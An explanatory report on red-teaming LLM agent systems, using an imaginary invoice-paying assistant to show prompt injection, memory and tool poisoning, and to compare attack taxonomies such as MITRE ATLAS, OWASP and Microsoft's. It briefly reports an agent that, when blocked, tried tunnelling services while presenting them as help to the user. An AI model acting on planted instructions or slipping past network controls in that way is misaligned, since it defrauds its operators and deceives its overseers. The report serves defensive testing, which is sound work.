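# Red-teaming LLM agents and their orchestrators: attack taxonomies and repeated testing

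## Agents, orchestrators and what a red team tests

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small piece of text. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to software tools that let it, for example, send an email, change a file or move money. Many companies now run several agents together under an orchestrator, which is an agent or program that divides a task, gives the parts to other agents (its sub-agents) and acts on what they return. The agentic stack consists of the model, its instructions, memory, tools and permissions, the other agents, and the code that connects these parts.

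Red-teaming means attacking a system, with authorisation, to find its weaknesses before an adversary does. Red teams that test agents usually work from an attack taxonomy, which is a structured list of attacks. They repeat tests after the system changes because a new model, tool or permission can reopen an old weakness.

### How an agent works

An agent runs in a loop:

1. The software around the model assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will work from. This includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and anything the agent has already fetched.
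2. The model writes a plan or a next step.
3. If that output contains a request for a tool, the software runs the tool with the details the model filled in.
4. The software adds the tool's output to the context and runs the model again, until the model gives a final answer or hits a limit.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes agents in much the same way. It locates the danger in the last step, when tool results come back as new context, because someone who can influence a result can influence the agent's next action.

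An orchestrator adds delegation, shared memory and returned results to an agent system. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026), a security analysis of multi-agent systems that carry out hacking tests, describes the orchestrator as the software layer that coordinates the sub-agents. It may run some tools itself, typically to manage memory or start new sub-agents, and it keeps the session state and intermediate results in a database or file store. A sub-agent typically works from the task the orchestrator wrote for it, and the orchestrator works from the sub-agent's report, so each may miss things the other saw.

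### One invoice, step by step

In an imaginary office assistant, an orchestrator directs a mail-reading agent, a file agent with access to the company's shared folders, and a payments agent that can instruct the bank. The table shows the path of one harmless invoice through this system and marks each trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one.

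| Step | What happens | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employee asks the assistant to pay this week's invoices | User boundary: a person's request enters the system |
| 2 | The orchestrator tells the mail agent to look for invoices | None: the mail agent is the less trusted of the two |
| 3 | The mail agent opens a stationery supplier's email with an invoice for €480 | Mail boundary: an outsider's text enters an agent's context |
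| 4 | The mail agent reports the supplier, amount, account number and due date | Report boundary: a sub-agent's result enters the orchestrator's context |
| 5 | The orchestrator saves these details | Memory boundary: the details enter a store that other agents will read later |
| 6 | The file agent finds the purchase order and the supplier's record, and reports a match | File boundary: text that many employees can edit enters an agent's context. The match then crosses the report boundary |
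| 7 | The orchestrator tells the payments agent to pay €480 | Payment boundary: a request reaches the only agent that can move money |
| 8 | The bank's software confirms the payment | Tool boundary: another company's output enters an agent's context |
| 9 | The orchestrator tells the employee that the invoice is paid | None |

Nothing goes wrong here, but the account number in step 7 came from an outsider in step 3. By step 7 it is part of an order from the orchestrator, so the payments agent has no obvious reason to treat it as suspect. The file agent's comparison of the number with the supplier's record is the only check that does not depend on the email.

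Agents tend to make default assumptions about what crosses each boundary. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists these by layer: agents treat tool outputs as facts about the world, treat whatever memory returns as reliable context, and trust messages from other agents according to the sender's role or rank. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance from six agencies in five countries, advises against relying on these assumptions. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the guidance on 1 May. It recommends controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, strict limits on handoffs between agents, and separate roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". In the office assistant, the mail agent is a reader and the payments agent is an actuator. Separating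 them prevents the agent that reads strangers' mail from making payments itself.

### Why text can act as an instruction

A well-written conventional program keeps commands and data separate, but a language model receives both as one sequence of text. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in the model's context that the model then follows as though they came from the developer or user.

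*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The developer meant the CV as data, but the model has no separate category for data and only predicts the next token from the text.

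The article's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. NIST calls the flaw behind prompt injection similar. David C agrees but thinks the comparison misleads people about the remedy. Developers can fix SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the user's input so that the database never interprets it as a command. Nobody has an equivalent for language models. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions from the right source, or mark which parts of the context are data, but both only make a successful attack less likely. David C would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In older security usage, a confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them on their behalf.

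In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the system. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, a company gives an agent broad permissions so that it can install software updates. An insider without administrator rights asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something an agent will read, without using the system directly. Microsoft calls this cross-domain prompt injection, or XPIA. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications they built on GPT-4. They sorted the attacks by how the text arrives. An attacker can leave it on a web page for a search to fetch, email it to an assistant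 that processes mail, or persuade a user to paste it in. A short first injection can also tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, which makes the visible part easier to miss.

For the office assistant, an indirect injection could be a line of white type in an invoice, stating that the supplier's bank details have changed and that the file check is unnecessary. The line crosses the mail boundary as text in an attachment. If the mail agent repeats it in its report, it crosses the next boundary as the mail agent's own finding.

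Chu calls this pattern principal trust inversion. A deployed agent should rank its sources of instruction, with the developer first, then the operator (the company that runs it), then the user, and the outside environment last. Most implementations in effect treat text from the environment as highly trusted. Chu traces every surveyed attack on the tool layer to this one cause. The claim that this holds for every attack deserves some caution because a single author did the survey's coding, but Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the same mechanism.

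### What the attacker controls, knows and wants

Whether any of this matters for a given company depends on who might attack it and how. A threat model writes that down.

A red team first needs to define what the attacker controls. NIST distinguishes four kinds of attackers: those who can only query a model, those who can alter resources the model will read, those who can tamper with its training data, and those who control the model itself. Indirect prompt injection requires only the ability to alter resources. If an assistant reads email, anyone who has its address can do this by sending it a message.

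An attacker's knowledge of a system ranges from black-box (the attacker sees only inputs and outputs) to white-box (full access, including the model's internal weights). Limiting that knowledge protects the system less than one might hope. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an automated attack method that the researchers first tried on agents from the Qwen model family. When they switched the target to Gemma-3-12B, from a different family, a strong attack generator could still expose meaningful weaknesses.

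NIST groups attackers' goals into four categories: disrupting the service, making the system act against its purpose, obtaining private information, and getting round restrictions on what it may produce. Chu adds persistence, because an attacker who gets text into an agent's long-term memory may be willing to wait weeks for the result.

Three attackers on the office assistant show how different the resulting tests are:

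- A fraudster who poses as a supplier controls one email and its attachment, knows little about the assistant, and wants €480 or rather more sent to another account.
- An employee who may use the assistant but may not approve payments controls the wording of requests, sees every answer, and can try again all afternoon.
- Someone who has broken into a minor third-party tool that the file agent uses controls what that tool returns. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance works through a close relative of this case, in which an attacker compromises a low-risk tool in a procurement agent's workflow, inherits the agent's excessive privileges, and changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert.

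*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that red teams on high-risk systems document the attacker's capabilities, the tools within reach, how much social engineering the rules allow, and what counts as success, such as a leak or an unauthorised tool call. Readers need these details to judge how serious a result is. For example, getting a payment through is much more alarming if the red team began with one email than if it began with an administrator's password.

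### Benchmarks, penetration tests and chatbot tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Anyone can run it on many systems and compare the results, but its tasks don't reflect a particular company's suppliers, folders or payment rules. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns that existing evaluations of agent security can be sensitive to small changes of wording and only partly capture real deployments. A red team chooses its attacks for the system it is testing and changes them according to what it sees, although some benchmarks now provide a simulated environment in which the attacker can adapt too. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends automated suites for breadth and human attackers for depth.

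A conventional penetration test is also an authorised attack by people who adapt. The testers look for ways into computers and networks, such as an unpatched server, a stolen key or an account with too many rights. An agentic stack has all of these weaknesses, and the guidance recommends penetration tests alongside red-team exercises. But an attack on an agent, such as a fraudulent invoice, can succeed even when every login is valid and all the software works as its programmers intended. The logs may show nothing unusual, because the payment was made under a trusted agent's identity. The same prompt can also lead an agent to different actions on different runs, so one failed attempt is only weak evidence that an attack doesn't work.

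Practitioners writing on Mondaq, a site for professional and legal commentary, think testing an agent is closer to full-scope penetration testing than to clever prompt-writing, although the agent can help defeat its own controls. They describe one engagement in which an agent, when its route to the outside network was blocked, tried one tunnelling service after another and presented each attempt as help for the user. They sell such tests and do not name the product, so this example illustrates the problem but is not evidence of how common it is.

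While a red team for a language model looks for harmful text, in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) a red team for an agent looks for harmful actions, which may take a sequence of inputs across several turns, tools, agents or sessions to produce. An agent that answers politely while sending data out through a tool call passes the chatbot test but fails the agent test. If the office assistant replies "your invoice has been paid", the text is fine, but the tester needs to check which account received the money. The same work counts it as a second finding if testers cannot explain what happened from the system's own records.

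### What a test of the model alone misses

Developers red-team their models before release, but *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that a company building on such a model also needs to test the whole system, because some failures arise only when agents coordinate, people work with them, or an agent adapts to its surroundings.

Chu gives a structural reason to expect this, arguing that a defence which reads only one layer of the stack has no power to detect an attack whose content sits entirely in another. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, which assume that the layers share nothing, and real layers are less cleanly separated. The point still holds for the office assistant, because a filter on the employee's requests doesn't read the supplier's attachment.

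In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, on 38 harmful requests that it refused when asked plainly. They first attacked the model by itself, using a second model to rewrite each request up to four times in response to the refusals. This worked for 15 of the 38 requests.

They then put the same model into a sales-analysis system with six agents: one that talked to the user, a manager, and four specialists under the manager. Four ordinary queries produced 29 separate model calls, and the researchers attacked at each one. Of the 15 prompts that had succeeded against the model alone, between 13% and 87% worked, depending on the point of attack. They worked best when inserted as a message from the user (57% on average) and worst as the output of a tool (40%, which is still high). This suggests that the position of a text in the context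 affects how the model treats it.

The attacking model was also tested on 15 of the 23 requests that had failed against the model alone. Some of these succeeded when it could see the agent's full context and refine its attempts there. The average success rate was 46% at points where the agent was calling a tool and 37% elsewhere. The worst cases were among the handoffs between agents, but not all handoffs were equally dangerous, since the rate was 67% for the transfer to one specialist and 27% for the transfer to another.

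Extra attempts may explain part of the difference, because attackers had five rounds inside the system but four on the model alone, and inside the system they could start afresh at each of 29 points. The successful prompts were also unstable, losing 50 to 80% of their effect when the researchers inserted them again. The study covers only one model, set to low reasoning effort, in one application. It used a general list of harmful requests and had another model judge how harmful the output was, so it shows that a model's surroundings change what it will write, but it did not test whether an attacker could get an invoice paid.

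## How attack taxonomies for agents are built and revised

To find out whether an attacker could get a false invoice paid, a red team needs a list of attacks written for agents rather than a general list of harmful requests. Several groups publish lists of attacks on agents. The lists differ considerably in what an entry describes, how entries are ordered, what evidence an entry needs, and when the list is changed. These differences affect what a team tests and what it can fairly claim afterwards.

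Five taxonomies show the range:

- Microsoft's AI Red Team published its *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* in April 2025 and version 2.0 in June 2026.
- MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It grew out of a 2020 catalogue that Microsoft compiled with MITRE and 11 other organisations.
- OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025.
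- Chu's survey of research papers introduced the Layered Attack Surface Model (LASM).
- SnailSploit, a small independent research group, publishes the Adversarial AI Threat Modeling Framework (AATMF).

### What counts as an entry

Suppose the white text in the stationery supplier's invoice gives a fraudster's bank account number, and the orchestrator saves it to memory. A month later, the supplier sends a genuine invoice and the payments agent sends the money to the saved account. All five taxonomies have a category for this attack, but the categories are of different kinds.

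| Taxonomy | What an entry is | Ordering principle | Likely place of the invoice attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A way the system fails | Security or safety; new with agents or known before | Cross-domain prompt injection, memory poisoning |
| MITRE ATLAS | Something an attacker does | The attacker's goal at that stage | LLM Prompt Injection, AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory, AI Agent Tool Invocation |
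| OWASP Top 10 | A risk to an application | A numbered list of ten | Agent Goal Hijack, Memory & Context Poisoning |
| LASM | A part of the stack under attack | Layer, and delay before the harm | Tool layer, then memory layer, with the effect in a later session |
| AATMF | Something an attacker does | The attacker's objective | Goal Hijacking |

Microsoft's taxonomy classifies failure modes, including those that no attacker causes. Microsoft calls a failure a security failure if the system loses confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a safety failure if it harms users or society. The taxonomy also separates failures that are new with agents, such as those in the messages between them, from failures that other AI systems already had but that matter more in agents. Microsoft's example of a failure without an attacker is a system that gives some users worse service than others although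 nobody told it to, which a red team that only simulates attackers would not look for.

Every entry in ATLAS involves an attacker. MITRE took the format from ATT&CK, its older catalogue of intrusions into ordinary computer networks. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* explains that the columns of the ATLAS matrix are tactics, which are the attacker's goals, such as getting in, staying in or stealing data. Each column lists techniques, the methods for reaching that goal. Fourteen of the 16 tactics come from ATT&CK. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, cover how an attacker gains access to a model and prepares an attack on it. A team can thus describe one fraud as a sequence of techniques under successive goals, which suits planning an attack from start to finish.

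AATMF has a similar arrangement with more levels, which descend from tactics to techniques, procedures (variants of a technique) and the actual prompts. OWASP's ten entries are much broader, and a developer can read them in an afternoon.

Chu thinks that sorting attacks by type misdirects defenders. He cites two real incidents. In one, a malicious email tool secretly copied messages to an outsider. In the other, a doctored project file led GitHub's coding assistant to run an attacker's code. OWASP's older list for language-model applications labels both Insecure Plugin Design, but the remedy for the first is to verify tools before installing them, and the remedy for the second is to isolate what tools return.

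LASM therefore divides the stack into seven layers: foundation model, reasoning, memory, tool execution, coordination between agents, the ecosystem of outside components, and governance. Chu counts two attack surfaces as separate layers only if each has its own trust boundary and needs its own kind of defence. He then sorts attacks by the gap between planting and harm:

- T1: the harm comes within the same call to the model.
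- T2: it comes later in the same session.
- T3: it comes in a later session, by way of something the agent wrote to memory.
- T4: sessions do not bound the gap, because the attacker hid a trigger in the model's weights or because the agent's behaviour drifts without any single planted text.

The time axis is useful for testers because any test that ends with the session will miss a T3 attack like the delayed invoice. Chu's complaint about OWASP is weaker now. The newer agentic list has separate entries for supply-chain vulnerabilities and unexpected code execution, so his two incidents would probably fall under different entries.

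### What evidence an entry needs

OWASP's list is based on agreement among experts. The launch article, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, describes a public draft, thousands of comments, hundreds of contributors and a review board with members from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Cisco and others. The article gives no voting rule or threshold, so it is hard to tell how close the eleventh risk came to making the list.

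They also write that the ten entries "are not theoretical risks", and name an incident for six of them. They describe the other four without naming an incident: identity and privilege abuse, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, and the exploitation of human trust in agents. At least two of these four mainly affect multi-agent systems, so the list gives anyone testing an orchestrator no incidents to work from for those risks.

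Consensus of this kind shows that many informed people think a risk deserves attention. Its advantage is that it can reflect what practitioners have learned from confidential client work and can't publish. But it cannot show how often an attack succeeds, and people who read the same papers and attend the same conferences can all make the same mistake.

The lists are also not independent of one another. Pete Bryan, who led Microsoft's taxonomy, sat on OWASP's review board. So did the chief technology officer of Zenity, a security company that supplied many of the agent techniques in ATLAS. Sotiropoulos and colleagues note that Microsoft's taxonomy cites OWASP's earlier work on agent threats. Memory poisoning appears in all of these lists, but this overlap is weaker evidence than independent discoveries would be.

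Chu searched four databases for work from January 2021 to April 2026 and found 1,634 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant work, he kept 116 papers and assigned each to one or more cells of a grid of seven layers and four time classes, making 144 assignments in all. The number of papers in a cell measures how much attention researchers have paid to that kind of attack. A cell may have many papers because the attack is common, or only because it is easy to run in a university.

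He coded the papers alone, and nobody compared his coding with a second coder's. When a paper was ambiguous, he put it in the lower layer and the faster time class. This rule would tend to remove papers on slow attacks against the upper layers, where he found very little research. Another rule worked in the opposite direction by exempting 26 recent preprints on thinly studied areas from the usual minimum of 20 citations. In his sensitivity analysis, slow attacks against the upper layers stayed below 9% of all assignments when the coding was changed, compared with 6.3% in his own count. Research on these attacks therefore does seem sparse, although the exact percentage means little.

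The search also left out most conference talks by hackers, vendor advisories and red-team reports. Such sources are likely to describe attacks on working products, and Microsoft's second version draws on this kind of experience.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes version 1.0 as largely forward-looking, based on interviews with practitioners, threat modelling across the company and some early operational experience. This description slightly understates the role of red-teaming. In 2025 the team said it began by cataloguing failures found while red-teaming Microsoft's own agents. Other groups in the company then reviewed the list, and interviews with outside developers helped refine it. Version 2.0 adds findings from twelve months of engagements against deployed systems, and Microsoft says it added the new categories because those findings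 made a compelling enough case for them.

An engagement can show that an attack worked on a deployed system with its real permissions and approval screens. For a red team, this is the most useful of the three kinds of evidence, but it covers only the systems Microsoft's team tested and the attacks its testers thought to try. In the announcement, Microsoft ranks failures with terms such as "high frequency" but doesn't give the number of engagements or successes, so readers can't compute a rate. The team also says that its findings falsified some predictions from version 1.0, but doesn't name them there. Other teams could have used them to decide which tests to drop.

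MITRE handles the problem entry by entry. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a field called technique maturity, which records the level of evidence behind each technique:

- **Feasible:** the technique worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- **Realized:** a threat actor used it in a real-world incident.

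By these definitions, the indirect injection that Greshake and colleagues showed on Bing Chat would count as demonstrated, while an attack that had worked only on a laboratory agent would count as feasible. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that users can now filter the ATLAS matrix by grade.

This is the clearest rule of evidence in any of the five taxonomies, but one incident is enough for a technique to be graded "realized". The grade doesn't show how often the technique works, against which models, or whether developers have since fixed the weakness. A team that tests only realized techniques will also test each one only after it has been used against someone else.

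### A risk score and what goes into it

AATMF goes further and gives each technique a number. Its founders, Kai Aizen and Avraham Shemesh, write in *Why it exists* that they want teams to compare a prompt injection and an attack on an orchestrator on one scale. SnailSploit's *Volume III* lists 16 techniques under the tactic "Agentic & Orchestrator Exploitation", each with exactly ten procedures, for a total of 160. The identical counts look more like the product of a template than a tally of observed attacks.

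SnailSploit's *Volume I* (2026) gives the formula:

Risk = (L × I × E) / 6 × (D / 6) × R × C

The first five inputs run from 1 to 5. L is likelihood, I is impact, E is how easily an attacker can carry out the technique, D is how hard it is to detect, and R is how hard it is to recover from. C is a cost factor from 0.5 to 2.0. SnailSploit's own example sets the first five inputs to 3 and the cost factor to 1:

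1. L × I × E is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and 27 / 6 = 4.5.
2. D / 6 is 0.5, which brings the score to 2.25.
3. Multiplying by R = 3 and C = 1 gives 6.75, which the calculator rounds to 6.8.

Scores from 0 to 99 fall in the lowest band, "Info". The higher bands are Low (from 100), Medium (from 150), High (from 200) and Critical (from 250). A tester who took the invoice fraud seriously might rate the first five inputs at 4 and the cost factor at 1.5, which gives a score of about 43, still in the Info band.

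Under the formula, no attack can score above Medium. With every input at its maximum, it gives (125 / 6) × (5 / 6) × 5 × 2, or about 173.6. With the cost factor at 1, which SnailSploit labels standard business impact, the maximum is about 87, so every attack is rated Info. The printed scores for the 16 agent techniques range from 210 to 275, so the formula cannot have produced them. They may come from an older formula, or somebody may have assigned them directly. All 16 are multiples of five, which perhaps suggests they were assigned directly.

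SnailSploit doesn't print the input values beside these scores, so nobody can check them or adjust them for a different system. The formula also counts much the same quality twice, because likelihood and ease overlap. The top rating for likelihood is an "automated, commodity attack", and the top rating for ease is "automated tools, zero skill required". *Volume I* defines the cost factor as the economic damage to the victim, but *Why it exists* defines it as how cheap the attack is to mount. A cheap attack that does little damage would get a low value under the first definition and a high value under the second.

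Multiplying ratings also assumes that the steps between them have a definite size. If a tester moves likelihood from "possible" (3) to "likely" (4), the risk score goes up by a third, but the labels don't imply an increase of any particular size.

Testers can still draw on AATMF's techniques and procedures for ideas, but its scores are a poor guide to what to test first. A company that reported those scores to its board as measured risk would be misleading the board.

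### How the lists change

Microsoft gives four developments behind its revision:

- **Open-source agents spread quickly.** OpenClaw, a framework for building agents that anyone can download, appeared in January 2026. An early security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. Within the first week more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking keys and credentials, and its plugin marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins.
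- **The Model Context Protocol (MCP) became the usual way to connect agents to outside tools.** In 2025 the public register of software vulnerabilities gained 99 entries for MCP-related software.
- **Computer-use agents went into production.** These operate a screen as a person would, so an attacker can hide instructions in what they see.
- **The red team had a year of engagements behind it.**

Only the last of these concerns better evidence. The other three are changes in the systems companies run, and would have required a revision even if every prediction in version 1.0 had been right.

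The revision added seven categories, for different reasons. Visual attacks on computer-use agents had no real predecessor in version 1.0, while goal hijacking grew out of the existing category of agent compromise. Microsoft decided that the old category did not distinguish taking over an agent from quietly redirecting its goal while leaving it otherwise intact. In the invoice fraud, for example, the payments agent does its ordinary job for the wrong person without being taken over.

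ATLAS changes more often. The table shows four of its releases.

| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 101 | about 70 | 57 |

The 2021 figures come from MITRE's launch note (2021). The November 2025 figures come from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI that cites MITRE's changelog. The count of 101 techniques in the May release comes from MITRE's data file (2026), and the other May counts come from CyberDefenders.

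ATLAS gained 36 techniques in its first four years and 35 in the next eight months. MITRE also had more people working on it, so the faster growth does not necessarily mean that attackers became much more inventive. Cunningham and Dotter describe a project, begun in 2024, in which 16 companies and other organisations helped to extend ATLAS. They also describe a simpler way to submit entries and a move to monthly releases.

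Attacks on agents account for much of the growth. The September 2025 release included 14 techniques and sub-techniques that Zenity and MITRE adapted from Zenity's matrix of attacks on agents. These techniques include poisoning an agent's memory or conversation thread, changing its configuration, discovering its tools, and sending data out through a tool call.

MITRE's first update of 2026 added five more attack techniques with Zenity's help, including stealing credentials through an agent's tools, destroying data through those tools, and "clickbait" that lures a browsing agent into a harmful click. Vectra AI reports that in February MITRE added entries for publishing poisoned agent tools and for escaping from an agent's isolated environment to the host computer. Zenity sells protection for agents, so it has a commercial interest in a longer list. But it also attacks agents regularly, which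 few people without a commercial interest do.

MITRE's OpenClaw investigation shows how an incident becomes an entry in ATLAS. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, explains that MITRE's team mapped the steps of each incident to ATLAS and looked for chokepoints, meaning techniques that attackers depend on. In one of the four case studies from MITRE (2026), an indirect prompt injection leads the agent to run a script that plants instructions in the agent's future system prompts. The attacker can then send new commands from a remote server without repeating the injection.

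The investigation identified seven techniques that were new to ATLAS. According to Adversa AI, another security vendor, MITRE noted that attackers or researchers had already used all seven elsewhere. MITRE published them on 9 February, within weeks of OpenClaw's launch. Annual revision would have been much slower, although monthly updates make more work for the people who use the list.

OWASP limits its list to ten risks, so to add one it must merge or drop another. More detail can go into the longer taxonomy of agent threats behind the Top 10, which OWASP updated to version 1.1 at the same time to keep the two consistent. Chu extended his survey by rerunning the same queries for May 2025 to April 2026, which added 22 papers.

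AATMF has had three versions, which SnailSploit dates to 2024 (version 1.0), late 2024 (version 2.0) and February 2026 (version 3). Version 3 probably has 15 tactics. *Volume I* gives 20 in its version history but 15 in its description of the framework, and the tactic numbers in its table of attackers stop at 15. *Why it exists* also gives 15.

Revisions cause problems for anyone who repeats tests, because old results keep their old labels. Before version 3, AATMF had 43 identifier collisions, so a team that logged only the identifier may not be able to tell which attack it ran. In September 2025 MITRE renamed the technique "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation", and a search for the new name will miss tests filed under the old one. When Microsoft separates goal hijacking from agent compromise, someone has to reread the earlier findings to see which category they now belong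 in.

New ATLAS releases also change coverage figures. A team that had tested 40 of the 66 techniques in September 2025 could report 61% coverage. By May 2026, the same 40 techniques would be 40% coverage because ATLAS had grown. CyberDefenders advises citing the release along with any count, and the same advice applies to any percentage a red team reports.

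## What the taxonomies cover and where they are thin

A coverage percentage also depends on how attacks are divided into categories, which varies between lists. Some attacks that matter for orchestrators have no category of their own in most lists.

### Twelve attack classes in five lists

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a cloud security industry body, released a guide to red-teaming agents in August 2025. It is a testing manual, so it leaves threat modelling to a separate CSA framework. According to the summary *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, the guide has twelve categories, each with numbered sub-tests and steps for testers. In one step, testers use a compromised agent's credentials to try to enter connected systems and see how far the damage could spread.

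The table below matches twelve classes of attack to this guide and to four lists from the previous section. Five of the classes need a definition:

- **Orchestrator state** is the orchestrator's record of the task, such as which checks are complete and what each sub-agent reported. An attacker can corrupt it through a sub-agent's answer.
- **Cascading failure** means that one false signal passes through several automated steps and does more damage at each.
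- **Session contamination** means that an attacker introduces data early in a session that biases the agent's later steps, although no single step sets off a safety control.
- **Visual attacks** on computer-use agents rely on content that looks harmless to a person, such as text too small to read.
- **Disclosure of internal design** means that the agent reveals, for example, its tool names, the structure of its system prompt or the rule for when it asks a person to approve something.

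| Attack class | OWASP Top 10 | Microsoft 2.0 | MITRE ATLAS | CSA guide | AATMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal hijacking | Agent Goal Hijack | Goal Hijacking | Near: LLM Prompt Injection | Goal and Instruction Manipulation | Goal Hijacking |
| Tool misuse | Tool Misuse | Near: MCP / Plugin Abuse | AI Agent Tool Invocation | Near: Authorization and Control Hijacking | Near: Data Exfiltration via Agent |
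| Identity and privilege abuse | Identity & Privilege Abuse | Inter-Agent Trust Escalation | Near: stealing credentials through an agent's tools | Authorization and Control Hijacking | Near: Lateral Movement |
| Supply chain | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Agentic Supply Chain Compromise | AI Agent Tool Poisoning; Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool | Supply Chain and Dependency Attacks | Supply Chain Attacks via Agents |
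| Code execution | Unexpected Code Execution | – | Near: Escape to Host | None | – |
| Memory poisoning | Memory & Context Poisoning | Memory poisoning | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | Memory and Context Manipulation | Near: RAG & Knowledge Base Manipulation |
| Messages between agents | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Inter-Agent Trust Escalation | – | Orchestration and Multi-Agent Exploitation | – |
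| Orchestrator state | None | Near: flow manipulation | – | A sub-test of Orchestration and Multi-Agent Exploitation | Near: Agentic & Orchestrator Exploitation (a whole tactic) |
| Cascading failure | Cascading Failures | – | – | Impact Chain and Blast Radius | – |
| Session contamination | Memory & Context Poisoning | Session Context Contamination | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Thread | Memory and Context Manipulation | – |
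| Visual attacks | None | Computer Use Agent Visual Attack | Near: "clickbait" for browsing agents | None | – |
| Disclosure of internal design | None | Capability / Architecture Disclosure | Near: discovering an agent's tools | Near: goal extraction, a sub-test of Goal and Instruction Manipulation | – |

"Near" marks an entry that covers only part of the class. "None" means that no main entry in the list is named for the class. A dash marks an unconfirmed match and should not count as a gap. Microsoft's announcement of version 2.0 names the seven new categories but only some of the older ones. ATLAS and AATMF are long enough that they may cover a class under an unexpected name.

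Supply-chain attacks and memory poisoning have a full or near match in every column. Only the CSA guide has a named test for orchestrator state. It lists "orchestrator state poisoning via managed-agent responses" as one of seven sub-tests in its multi-agent category. OWASP's closest entry is Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, which Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate with spoofed messages that misdirect whole groups of agents. A sub-agent that passes on a false report without altering it is not spoofing, so a tester could follow the OWASP entry and miss that case.

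Some matching entries also differ in scope. OWASP puts memory and context in one entry, while ATLAS separates them. *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, a page in MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, D3FEND, gives the ATLAS definition. The attacker either gets the model to store instructions in its memory or plants them in a conversation whose earlier messages the model rereads. Instructions planted in a conversation can disappear when it ends, so a team needs a different test for each kind of attack.

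The twelve classes leave out attacks on human approval, although Microsoft's testers exploited these more consistently than any other failure. OWASP calls them Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, and the CSA guide calls them Checker-Out-of-the-Loop. The guide also has categories for exhausting an agent's resources, exploiting facts it invents, and making its actions impossible to trace. A team that tested only for the twelve classes would miss all of these.

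### One attack with several labels

Suppose a fraudster sends the office assistant an invoice with a false account number, and has also broken into the third-party tool that the file agent uses to look up suppliers. The tool returns the false number as the supplier's account number on record, with a note that finance has approved the change. The file agent reports a match. The orchestrator marks the check as complete and tells the payments agent to pay €480.

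| Scheme | Categories that fit |
|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities; Cascading Failures; Agent Goal Hijack, if the note counts as an instruction |
| Microsoft 2.0 | Agentic Supply Chain Compromise; cross-domain prompt injection; MCP / Plugin Abuse, if the tool connects through MCP |
| MITRE ATLAS | AI Agent Tool Poisoning; LLM Prompt Injection; AI Agent Tool Invocation |
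| CSA guide | Supply Chain and Dependency Attacks; Orchestration and Multi-Agent Exploitation; Impact Chain and Blast Radius |
| AATMF | Supply Chain Attacks via Agents; Goal Hijacking |
| LASM | Ecosystem layer; tool layer |

The three labels describe successive steps of one attack in ATLAS, but in the OWASP list they are alternative descriptions of the same event, so two competent testers could label the event differently.

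The label can also depend on something the agent never sees. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* describes an attacker who alters a tool already built into the agent's environment, for example by redirecting its output. D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* describes one who leaves false content where an unaltered tool will retrieve it. If the fraudster had edited the supplier's record in a shared folder, the second label would apply, but the file agent would receive the same text. A tester who simulates the attack by inserting that text at the tool's output could claim to have covered either technique or both.

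LASM, Chu's layered model, has the same problem. His coding rules assign an attack to the tool layer if its content arrives in a tool's output and to the ecosystem layer if the compromise was in place before the agent started running, and both conditions hold here.

This makes coverage easy to inflate. A team that ran only the supplier-tool attack could report 10% coverage of the OWASP list if it counted the attack under one label, or 30% if it counted it under three. Neither figure reflects how many variants the team tried or whether any succeeded.

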